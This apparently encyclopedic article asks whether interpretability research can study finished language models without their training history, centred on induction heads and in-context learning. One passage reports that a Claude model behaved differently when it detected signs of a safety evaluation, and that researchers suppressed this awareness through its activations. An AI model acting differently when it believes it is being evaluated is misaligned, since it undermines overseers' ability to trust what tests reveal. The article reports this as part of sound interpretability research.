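# Can a model's in-context learning and circuits be studied separately from its training?

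## The question and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a neural network, such as a language model, produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. Most researchers in the field study a model after training, when its internal numbers no longer change. Others think that a structure inside a model is easy to misread unless one has watched it form, so they compare copies of the model saved at many points in training. Researchers disagree about how much the study of finished models can reveal without that history. Much of the evidence concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or a task from its prompt, because researchers have studied it both in finished models and during training.

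### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the others. Training starts from random weights. At each training step, the model predicts the next token at many places in a batch of text, and an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gave 5%. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one training step.

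Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token in the prompt, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that add to them. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a "query" from the current token's vector, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector of each token available to it. It then multiplies the query with each key, turns the resulting scores into shares that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. When token *i* is the current token, the share for token *j* is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The result goes into the current token's vector, where later layers can use it. An induction head, for instance, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies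 what followed it. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular prompt. They change with every prompt, while the weights are fixed once training ends.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. In their long survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a circuit as part of the model's full wiring diagram, where the nodes are components such as attention heads and the edges are flows of information. A circuit diagram is only a hypothesis, and researchers have two standard ways of testing it.

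One is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what the model loses. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 30 after a researcher replaces one head's output with that head's average output. The head then matters for those questions, at least in this model as it stands. The other test is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation on one prompt with the same activation from another prompt. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 after "The capital of France is" and 0.02 after "The capital of Poland is". If copying one head's output from the French prompt into the Polish one raises "Paris" to 0.41, the patch has recovered (0.41 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or half, of the gap.

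Patching can also show whether a circuit is enough by itself to produce a behaviour. The researcher overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from a prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour, then checks whether the behaviour survives. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They also stress that models often have several pathways for the same job, so when an ablation does no damage, the reason may only be that another pathway took over.

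The last term, phase change, means a short stretch of training in which a structure or an ability develops much faster than before or after. It can happen inside the model, in its behaviour, or in both at different times. Phase changes are hard to detect in the overall loss, since a model may acquire many small abilities abruptly at different times while the average loss falls smoothly. Some apparent jumps, however, result from how an ability is measured. If an answer is four tokens long and counts only when all four are right, raising the chance of getting each token right from 50% to 90% raises the chance of a correct answer from 6% to 66%. In 2023, Schaeffer and coauthors made this objection to reported "emergent abilities". Barez and colleagues accept it for some cases but not all, because sharp changes also appear in smooth measures such as the loss on individual examples.

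### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning means using material in the prompt to predict better, without any change to the model's weights. With in-weights learning, the model instead answers from associations that training stored in its weights. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France is drawing on its weights. If the prompt gives the capital of an invented country, and the model later names that capital correctly, it must have got the answer from the prompt.

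Researchers measure in-context learning in two different ways that are easy to confuse. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly after seeing a handful of worked examples. Suppose each prompt gives three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word by itself. A model that completes 130 of 200 such prompts correctly has a few-shot accuracy of 65%. Without the examples it might complete 40 of 200, or 20%, since a bare English word hardly indicates that a translation is wanted. The examples add 45 percentage points, but the model must already have the French vocabulary in its weights. A rise in few-shot accuracy during training could therefore come from better use of the prompt or just from a larger vocabulary.

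The token-loss difference can be measured without a task. It is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts, so a higher number means a larger gain from context. If a model has an average loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4, which means that with the longer context it gives the right token about one and a half times the probability (as a geometric average). Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same model would score −0.4 in their work.

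The subtraction removes the effect of general competence, so a model that improves equally at both positions keeps the same difference. But the difference can also shrink without the model getting worse at anything. If further training lowers the loss at the 50th token to 2.8 and leaves the loss at the 500th at 2.6, the difference halves. The two measures also don't have to improve together. A model that copies a character's surname from the start of a story will do better at the 500th token, but this may not help at all with the translation prompts.

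### Four questions

"Can circuits be studied separately from training?" is really several questions, and they do not all have the same answer. Of any circuit one can ask:

- What does the finished circuit compute?
- Does the model rely on it?
- Why did it form?
- Will it be there in another training run, or after more training?

Examining and ablating a model's weights is the direct way to find out what a circuit computes and whether the model relies on it, because both are facts about that one set of weights. Explaining why the circuit formed requires at least a record of training, and preferably an experiment that changes it. Whether the circuit will recur can be studied only partly without looking at training. Twenty finished models trained from different random starting weights would show how regularly it appears, without any intermediate checkpoints. Finding out whether more training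 removes it requires training the model further and checking again.

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra sorts the evidence more finely into observational evidence (the structure and the ability are both present), correlational evidence (across many models, more of one goes with more of the other) and causal evidence (changing the structure changes the ability). Each kind can come from finished models or from their development. Final-model analysis, which examines only finished models, therefore includes experiments as well as observations of a single network, and it can include comparisons across many models.

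### The case for watching training

Saphra is also the best-known advocate of the opposite approach, which is to study how a model develops during training. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she criticized interpretability methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it got there. She compared them to biology before Darwin, when people explained an animal's traits with stories about their purpose. Evolution supplied other explanations, and she thinks four of them also apply to neural networks.

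A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, meaning that it had a function early in training but no longer does. It may depend on an earlier structure having developed first. Two structures may compete, so that one is weak because the other is strong. A structure may also be a side effect of training that never had a function, like junk DNA in Saphra's description. She considers vestigial structures plausible in language models in particular because the models' early behaviour is so unlike their later behaviour. At first their predictions resemble those from a table of common word sequences, and they show grammatical patterns only later.

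Saphra's main example concerns syntax. Researchers had found that words close together in a sentence's grammatical tree also have similar internal representations, and took this as a sign that the model handles sentences hierarchically. But "football match" is both a grammatical unit and a very common pair of words. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", the weaker link between "uncle" and "football" might only reflect how rarely the two words occur together. The trained model's representations are consistent with both explanations. Saphra finds the hierarchical one more credible because, during training, models first encode local relations, then learn long-distance ones more easily when they can build them from short familiar phrases.

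A second example comes from her own work. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times from different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, which differed in how well the classifiers handled new kinds of input. Training runs might have been getting trapped in different regions, or one cluster might have held slower runs that would have joined the better cluster given time. Intermediate checkpoints could distinguish the two explanations. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, while some others crossed over to the better one. This is a fairly modest use of training history, and it is convincing because the second explanation was a claim about what would happen with more training.

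Ablation and patching are causal tests, but they may not expose a useless leftover. Saphra explained why in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Suppose that switching off a neuron ruins a model's French. The neuron may produce French, or it may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that disturbing it does some other kind of damage. If a structure is responsible for an ability, she would expect the two to arise together in training, which can be checked. She also cites neurons that respond to a single class of image, which look essential to an image classifier but turn out not to be. In her post on the prinia, Saphra describes the reverse error. An ablation may show that a finished model does not need a structure, even though the model would never have reached its final solution without it, much as webbing might help an animal glide before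 it has wings.

These arguments challenge different claims. If a structure was a stepping stone in training but is now idle, ablation correctly shows that the model doesn't rely on it today. Its earlier role matters only for explaining why the circuit formed. The French neuron is a more serious problem because the model does rely on it, as the harm from removing it shows, yet inferring the neuron's job from that harm gives the wrong answer. More careful patching on the finished model might correct that inference. The training history might too, but two things can arise together because a third caused both. Saphra says explicitly that causal claims need interventions, including claims based on observing training.

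In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, turn the complaint into a standard for the whole field. They want a theory that explains why training produces the behaviours it does, and they propose three abilities as signs of progress towards one. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it starts, to intervene when a run is heading somewhere undesirable, and eventually to design a training procedure that reliably yields the properties they chose in advance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues don't treat these abilities as proof of understanding, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything. So far, researchers can routinely predict the loss from model size and computing budget, but they predict particular abilities much less well. Biderman, Khan and colleagues think most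 circuit research falls short because it examines one model, often at one checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the circuit exists in a larger model or in one with a different random seed.

The paper replies to four opposing views:

- Engineering is sufficient: systems keep improving through experiments, benchmarks and repairs, so nobody needs a deeper theory. The authors grant the success but say that it gives limited guidance at the next scale and no warning of failures.
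- Neural networks are too complex, or training too random, for theory. They answer that partial theories already predict some things, and that thermodynamics and genetics deal with random processes perfectly well.
- AI systems will do the research, and it doesn't matter whether humans can follow it. This, they say, confuses better models with understanding.
- Safety cannot wait, so developers should fix harmful behaviour after training. The authors accept that such fixes are often necessary, but blame recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on the habit of relying on them.

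An interpretability researcher can want a theory in human terms and still think the finished circuit is the right thing to have a theory of. That is the view at issue here, and it doesn't quite match any of the four.

### The case for studying the finished model alone

That researcher has a strong starting point, because a model's finished weights fully determine the probabilities it computes on a given input. If two training runs reached identical weights by different routes, the two models would respond identically to every prompt, ablation and patch. Training history can affect what a model does only through its final weights, so it may be useful evidence about a circuit but isn't part of the circuit.

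Having all of a model's weights is not the same as having an explanation of how it works. Researchers can summarize billions of weights in many ways, and they have a limited set of tests for choosing among the summaries. The training history can rule some of them out. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement partly a practical one about which test to run next. Depending on the rival explanations, another patching experiment, a new set of prompts or a second random seed may be as useful as a series of training checkpoints.

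Saphra herself grants that some claims about a model don't require knowing its training history. In The Gradient, she writes that one can learn from a static model that certain neurons activate in the presence of a certain property, or that some kind of information remains accessible inside it. She adds that even ancient people could see what many organs were for: eyes see, hearts pump blood, "and brains are refrigerators". The last example is deliberately wrong, which slightly qualifies her concession.

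Analysis of the final model can also be useful without a complete explanation. Barez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety evaluation. Researchers found a direction in its activations that suppressed its awareness of being evaluated, and could then observe how the model behaved without that awareness. They did not have a full account of the mechanism or of how it arose in training.

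Ablation and patching need only one checkpoint. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that open up their models' internals to some degree rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that chances to compare several training runs of a large model are even rarer. For many widely used models, outsiders' only option is to study the finished weights. This limited access is a good reason to analyze final models, but it doesn't make that analysis sufficient.

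Training studies depend heavily on finished models. To follow a circuit through training, researchers need to know what to look for. They usually learn this by taking apart the completed circuit, then measure its pieces at earlier checkpoints. Saphra writes that repeating an analysis on several checkpoints adds "very little overhead". That is true for simple measurements such as test accuracy, but too optimistic for some internal ones, because a model's representations shift as it trains. Barez and colleagues warn that a tool fitted to one checkpoint works less well on another.

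In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect roughly this mutual dependence across the whole field. They argue for learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training that predicts broad statistical properties of networks. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics could explain how circuits form and when the working assumptions of circuit research hold, such as the assumption that a computation sits in an identifiable subset of components. Interpretability would give theorists definite phenomena to explain, as it already has with induction heads. Neither would replace the other, since a theory of broad statistics is too low-level to explain what a particular circuit means. Simon, Kunin and colleagues admit that the systems theorists currently understand are very primitive next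 to a large language model, so the theory's help in interpreting such models is still mostly hypothetical.

### Models with published checkpoints

Following a circuit through training requires a model with public checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved during training. The standard collection is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which has 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights) and 154 checkpoints for each model. The models come in eight sizes, with two of each size, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set of eight, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, and researchers can reconstruct exactly which text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. Comparable open model families at the time had far fewer checkpoints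 per model, with 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT.

The spacing of the checkpoints matters as much as their number. Pythia has one checkpoint at random initialization, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the regular checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. If a change begins and ends between two of them, it appears only as a difference between the two, and researchers can't tell from the checkpoints whether it happened all at once or gradually within that interval.

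The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) publishes the OLMo models in a similar spirit. Ai2 saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps and has released 267 of them for one OLMo model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a separate set of 37 checkpoints from the beginning of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2's training, covering the first 36,000 steps, or about 76 billion tokens. Ai2 released all intermediate checkpoints and the training text for the newest generation, *Olmo 3* (2025). It also released intermediate checkpoints for its OLMoE models, in which each token passes through only some of the network's components.

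The Pythia paper gave an early example of what such a record can reveal. It tested whether models do better at tasks whose key terms occur often in the training text. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, this link appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. The smaller models largely never acquired it. The finished models alone would have shown that the link exists in the large ones, but not that it appeared so late.

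They also used the record to test whether a model is more likely to memorise text that appears late in training, and concluded that a text's position made no difference. By 2026, however, Biderman and colleagues were reporting that later studies with better methods had found that models are more likely to memorise text from late in training.

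## Induction heads and the bump in the training loss

Researchers first found induction heads in small finished models, then followed them through training. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model. Three months later, many of the same researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed that this mechanism is behind most in-context learning, and that its arrival is visible in the training loss. Much of the later work on in-context learning starts from these two studies.

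### How two heads complete a pattern

Take the text "Nora Quill locked the shop, and Nora", and suppose that each word, and the comma, is one token. The obvious continuation is "Quill", even for a model that never met the name in training. The general rule is that after A B … A, the next token is probably B, whatever A and B are. Two attention heads in different layers can carry out this rule:

1. A "previous-token head" in an earlier layer gives nearly all its attention to the token just before the current one. At "Quill", it writes into the token's vector that "Nora" came before. At "locked", it writes that "Quill" came before, and so on through the text.
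2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its keys from these notes. At the second "Nora", its query amounts to "which token came after Nora?", and the key at "Quill" matches.
3. The head copies the identity of "Quill" to the current position. This raises the logit of "Quill", the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

If the match gives "Quill" a score of 6 and the seven other tokens score 0, "Quill" receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 7), or 98%, of the head's attention. If the current token has not occurred earlier in the text, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token and do nothing.

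A single layer is not enough because a head scores a pair of tokens from their two vectors alone. In the first layer, the vector at "Quill" contains no information about the "Nora" before it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves a more precise version of this claim, that a one-layer model can do the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can.

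One-layer models copy crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were copying heads, which repeat an earlier token wherever general word statistics make it plausible. The head learns these statistics in training and can combine them only imprecisely. For example, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. An induction head instead uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text.

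### Two tests on random tokens

Elhage and colleagues could read the circuit off the weights because their models had only attention layers. Normal transformers also have MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which transform each token's vector separately and are much harder to analyze. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It has to pass two tests:

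- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.
- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention a head gives to the tokens an induction head should attend to, measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. The tokens are random because in real text a head might find the right word through ordinary word statistics, while here only the repetition can help. The copying score compares how much a head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises all the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores form a continuum, but some heads score far above chance.

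The definition doesn't specify a mechanism. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different one, in which an earlier head looks up the *position* of the previous "Nora" and the induction head moves one place forward from there. The definition also doesn't cover translation, question answering or other uses of prompts. The study set out to discover whether heads that pass these two narrow tests also produce in-context learning in general.

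### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers over the course of training, with one training run each. These were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs; a series of large models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters; and a few models with a modified architecture. The researchers saved 200 checkpoints of each small model. They performed more than 50,000 head ablations in total because they repeated the ablations at successive checkpoints.

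In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. Olsson and colleagues report that the rise occurred at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 1 to 3 billion in the small models. For the large models, this was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared during the same period. In one-layer models, induction heads never formed and the token-loss difference never rose much.

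The change was large enough to show up as a bump in the overall loss, where most sudden gains are invisible. The bump is a period when the loss falls faster than just before or after, not a rise in the loss. One-layer models had no bump.

In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "The Dursleys" occurs several times, and during the phase change a model became much better at predicting its last token, "leys". But the model became worse at predicting the token after "Mrs" when "Mrs Potter" first appears. "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs", and the model now wrongly predicted it again. This mistake suggests that the model had learned to copy from earlier text, rather than improved at language in general.

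From this, Olsson and colleagues built six arguments for a much broader claim, that induction heads are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy. They graded each argument by how well it supported this claim:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
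| 1. The heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. A change of architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| 4. Some induction heads do more abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility |
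| 5. The known mechanism should help prediction | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They were more confident in the weaker claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning, and graded the evidence for it as strong and causal in both kinds of small model and as medium in large ones.

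### What the training history contributes

The first two arguments depend on training. Argument 1 is that two abrupt changes occur together. They are unlikely to fall in the same narrow window in so many models by chance, and over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms in that window. But the two changes could share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be when a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together. That would produce induction heads, and it could also produce other circuits that use the context. Results from one-layer models can't distinguish between these explanations, because those models have no second layer and wouldn't show the change under either one.

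The training schedule could also be a shared cause. The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping with the start of the phase change in the small models. Olsson and colleagues saw no sign that the schedule was responsible. They also found the same pattern in small models trained on a different dataset, made up only of internet books. Still, models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the 34 models are not 34 independent observations.

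The timing is also known only coarsely for large models. Their 14 or 15 checkpoints came at doubling intervals, so the four smallest models in that series have just one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at about 4.3 billion, and the previous one is at about 2.15 billion. Induction heads and in-context learning could have developed a billion tokens apart and still appeared simultaneous. Studies of open models have since looked at the timing more closely.

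Argument 2 is stronger because Olsson and colleagues changed something. In what they called the "smeared key" architecture, each head replaces the key at position *j* with a mixture:

*k*ⱼ (new) = *s* · *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

The number *s* lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own value. If *s* is close to 0, the key at "Quill" is nearly the key of "Nora", so a single head can match the earlier name without a previous-token head. If induction heads drive the rise in in-context learning, a one-layer model should now show that rise and a two-layer model might show it earlier, and both of these happened.

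This is good evidence against the idea that the rise requires layers to work together, because the modified model has only one layer. It is weaker evidence that induction heads alone are responsible, because smeared keys let every head use pairs of neighbouring tokens, which might help with other things too. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context. Bigger models may have additional mechanisms, or change mechanisms later in training.

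This second argument required checkpoints only to show that the change came earlier in two-layer models. Comparing the finished one-layer models was enough to show that the modified one used its context better, although someone first had to train it.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the co-occurrence argument more directly by greatly reducing a model's training signal for copying. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, the loss left out every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning any token that completed a pair seen earlier in the context. These tokens made up 31.7% of the text and remained in the model's input.

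By the end of training, the model that ignored induction-predictable tokens had 66% lower accuracy than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. The drop was due to which tokens it ignored, not how many. After 5,000 steps, it scored 13.3% on this test, while the ordinary model scored 93.7% and a third model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%.

That model never went through the phase change but still learned few-shot tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing". It learned them at about the same time as the ordinary model, and its final accuracy across 34 such tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Part of the ordinary model's apparent skill came from copying answers out of the examples. When Şahin and colleagues made sure that no example had the same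 answer as the question, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the other model scored 22.1%.

They also recalculated the token-loss difference using only positions where copying could not help. The ordinary model showed no sudden rise at those positions. So the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed was real, but it mainly reflects copying, and a model can learn at least some few-shot tasks without it. These tasks may still depend partly on induction heads, since the altered model still had some, though they were fewer and weaker. The main comparison also used only one random seed per condition, and neither model was good at the tasks. But the result fits other studies that Şahin and colleagues cite, which found that function vector heads, whose output encodes the task, matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy.

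### What finished models show

The third argument, ablation, tests whether a model currently uses its induction heads. Olsson and colleagues ran each small model once and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all the heads to attend to the same places as in the first run. The test therefore measures what a head passes on, but not how it affects where later heads attend. It would miss most of the value of a previous-token head, whose role is to direct the induction head's attention.

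In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads from the start of the phase change until the end of training. This is the strongest evidence in the study, and for the finished model it would have been just as strong without the earlier checkpoints. In a model without MLPs, the predictions are close to a sum of the heads' contributions, so removing one head gives a fair estimate of its share.

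The token-loss difference can easily mislead as a measure of in-context learning. Removing most of the *other* heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or context. If an ablation damages the model's general knowledge, context contributes more, so the model's in-context learning seems to improve even though the model has only got worse.

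Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP layer that did not really depend on it, and backup pathways can hide a head's importance. Olsson and colleagues considered their results for these models only suggestive about the majority claim. They did not ablate the large models, partly because of the compute required, which they estimated to grow with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. Testing a model ten times as large would take about 21 times as much compute.

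Later ablations show that a model can contain induction heads without depending much on any one of them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) covers eight small open models, each with at least one head that had a prefix-matching score of 0.87 or more. Removing the strongest induction head hurt copying significantly more than removing random heads in three models, but had a weak effect or no significant one in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

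Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead varied the training data. They trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on natural text, either alone or mixed with short sequences of repeated random tokens, using the same amount of computation. The repetition made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve few-shot accuracy. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt performance more than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz think that in the other models, the same function was spread across more interchangeable heads.

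The ablations measured how much each finished model relied on its strongest induction heads, but they could not have shown why the models differed. Sabry and Belz could trace the difference to the training text only because they had chosen that text. The same paper reports that when Crosbie and Shutova (2025) removed a small share of the strongest induction heads, the benefit of few-shot examples fell by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. So the heads matter for few-shot accuracy in some finished models, even if Şahin and colleagues are right that the ability can develop without the phase change.

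For their fourth argument, Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads that do more than copy literally. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found one that helped translate between English, French and German. As the model produced a translation, the head attended to the next word to translate in the earlier sentence, even where the word order differed. Another head handled an invented classification task, in which a month and an animal meant 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. When the model had to give the answer, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category. Both heads also passed the tests on random tokens.

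These heads may be doing a looser version of the same thing, matching tokens that are similar in meaning rather than identical. This makes it plausible that a mechanism for copying could support more abstract learning. But the examples are hand-picked, and nobody removed the heads to see whether the model's translations got worse. The translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that mainly copied text. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers need to process its output further.

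The fifth argument is that a head which works as described must help with prediction. It should find useful matches more often when there is more text to search, so the loss should fall towards the end of a long text. The evidence for the mechanism itself comes from Elhage and colleagues, who multiplied together the weight matrices along each path through their two-layer model. One product determines which tokens the induction head matches, and another determines what it copies. Both had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that the first matches tokens with themselves and the second makes the model more likely to predict a token the head attends to. The way they had picked out these heads did not guarantee that result.

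A replication published with the 2022 paper tested this account on other two-layer models that had already been trained. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group replaced the heads' real attention with idealized rules. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the induction head, the simple A B … A rule recovered about 65%. Also letting the head match two preceding tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter of its effect unexplained even in a toy model.

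This mechanistic evidence is very good at showing what the circuit computes, and it required no training history. On its own, it doesn't show how much of a model's in-context learning comes from the circuit. Olsson and colleagues thought induction heads were the main source in the two-layer model because the only other candidates were simple copying heads, which one-layer models also have without the same gain from context. The weights also don't show when the circuit formed or whether it formed suddenly.

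### From small models to large ones

The sixth argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Large models resembled small ones in all the measurements. They went through the same phase change, formed induction heads, and ended up with about the same token-loss difference. If a different mechanism took over at some size, one might expect some sign of it in these measurements.

Olsson and colleagues did not find this conclusive, and the main alternative explanation they describe is serious. Larger models have more heads, so they have more room for other circuits that combine heads across layers. If all such circuits form during the phase change, induction heads could be responsible for most of the improvement in a small model but only a minority of it in a large one, and the curves would look the same. Their data hint that large models do have additional mechanisms. In models with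 more than 16 layers, a few heads passed the prefix-matching test but had negative copying scores, meaning they attend to the token an induction head would copy and make it *less* likely.

The steady token-loss difference is weak evidence that the mechanism stays the same. Loss falls by about 0.4 between the 50th and 500th tokens in both a 13-billion-parameter model and a tiny two-layer model, but the large model predicts better at both positions, with most of its advantage coming within the first ten tokens. A further 0.4 improvement is probably harder when the loss is already lower, and may require other mechanisms. The same applies to a single model as it improves during training. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues considered their case more solid for the phase change than for the end of training. Finding out what a large model relies on at the end of training requires testing the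 fully trained model, not just early checkpoints.

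## When induction heads form in open language models

Olsson and colleagues dated the phase change to the first few billion tokens of training, but they had few early checkpoints of their large models. Other researchers have since seen induction heads form after as few as 64 million tokens. Much of this disagreement comes from how developers divide the training text among updates.

### Predicting the date from two settings

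Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size *B* (the number of passages a model processes before each weight update) and the context size *C* (the length of each passage in tokens). At up to 30 checkpoints per model, they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. This score stays low at first, climbs abruptly and then levels off, so they fitted three straight lines to it and took the start of the climb as the point when induction heads formed.

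They then fitted a formula for the number of updates, *U*, before the climb begins. They used 35 models, including six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

For Pythia, which has a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, the formula gives 573,800 / (13.0 × 113.0), or about 390 updates. Each update covers 2.1 million tokens, so induction heads should start to form after about 0.82 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of the way through training. For a model with a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 updates but only 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%. The number of tokens before induction heads form is therefore hard to interpret without the batch and context sizes.

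Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed, from 50 million to about 7 billion parameters. This agrees with Olsson and colleagues, who saw them form at similar times in large models of very different sizes.

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because the token count is the number of updates multiplied by *B* and *C*, so both sides of the comparison contain the same two settings. In a fairer test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77–93% of the variance. The Pythia models helped to fit the formula, so the Pythia result is not a true forecast. Aoyama and colleagues also refitted the formula on six combinations of settings with three random seeds each. This gave average exponents of 0.47 and 0.59, which would move the Pythia estimate to about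 330 updates. Pythia's nearest checkpoints, at 256 and 512 updates, are too far apart to distinguish 330 from 390.

This is still the kind of prediction that Biderman and colleagues asked for, since a developer can make it before training starts, but the formula uses no information about the model's internals. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that an update based on more text is a better update, up to a point. They also suggest, only as a plausible account, that a very long context could delay induction heads by giving them more places to search. Forming induction heads earlier does not always produce a better model. With the context size fixed at 1,024, larger batches made induction heads form earlier, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

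### Why repeated word pairs matter

An induction head is useful only if text repeats sequences of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish two properties of a text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability is how often such a token has the same successor as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A and the second E have the same successors as before, but the second B and F don't, so the reliability is 0.5.

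They trained 60 models on text generated from real word-pair statistics, varying the two properties. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.9, but not when these values were swapped. In both cases, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, but copying the earlier successor is right nine times in ten in the first text and only one time in ten in the second. So part of the reason the circuit forms is that gradient descent builds a copying rule where that rule usually lowers the loss.

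In natural text, raising the share of passages with repeated pairs made the climb steeper and the final heads stronger, but did not significantly change when the climb began. Induction heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where over 95% of passages had no repeated pair. But in text that Aoyama and colleagues generated so that one token had no bearing on the next, even frequent and reliable repetition did not produce heads with high prefix-matching scores. Other measures showed some copying there, and the researchers could not explain the discrepancy.

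### Changing the training text

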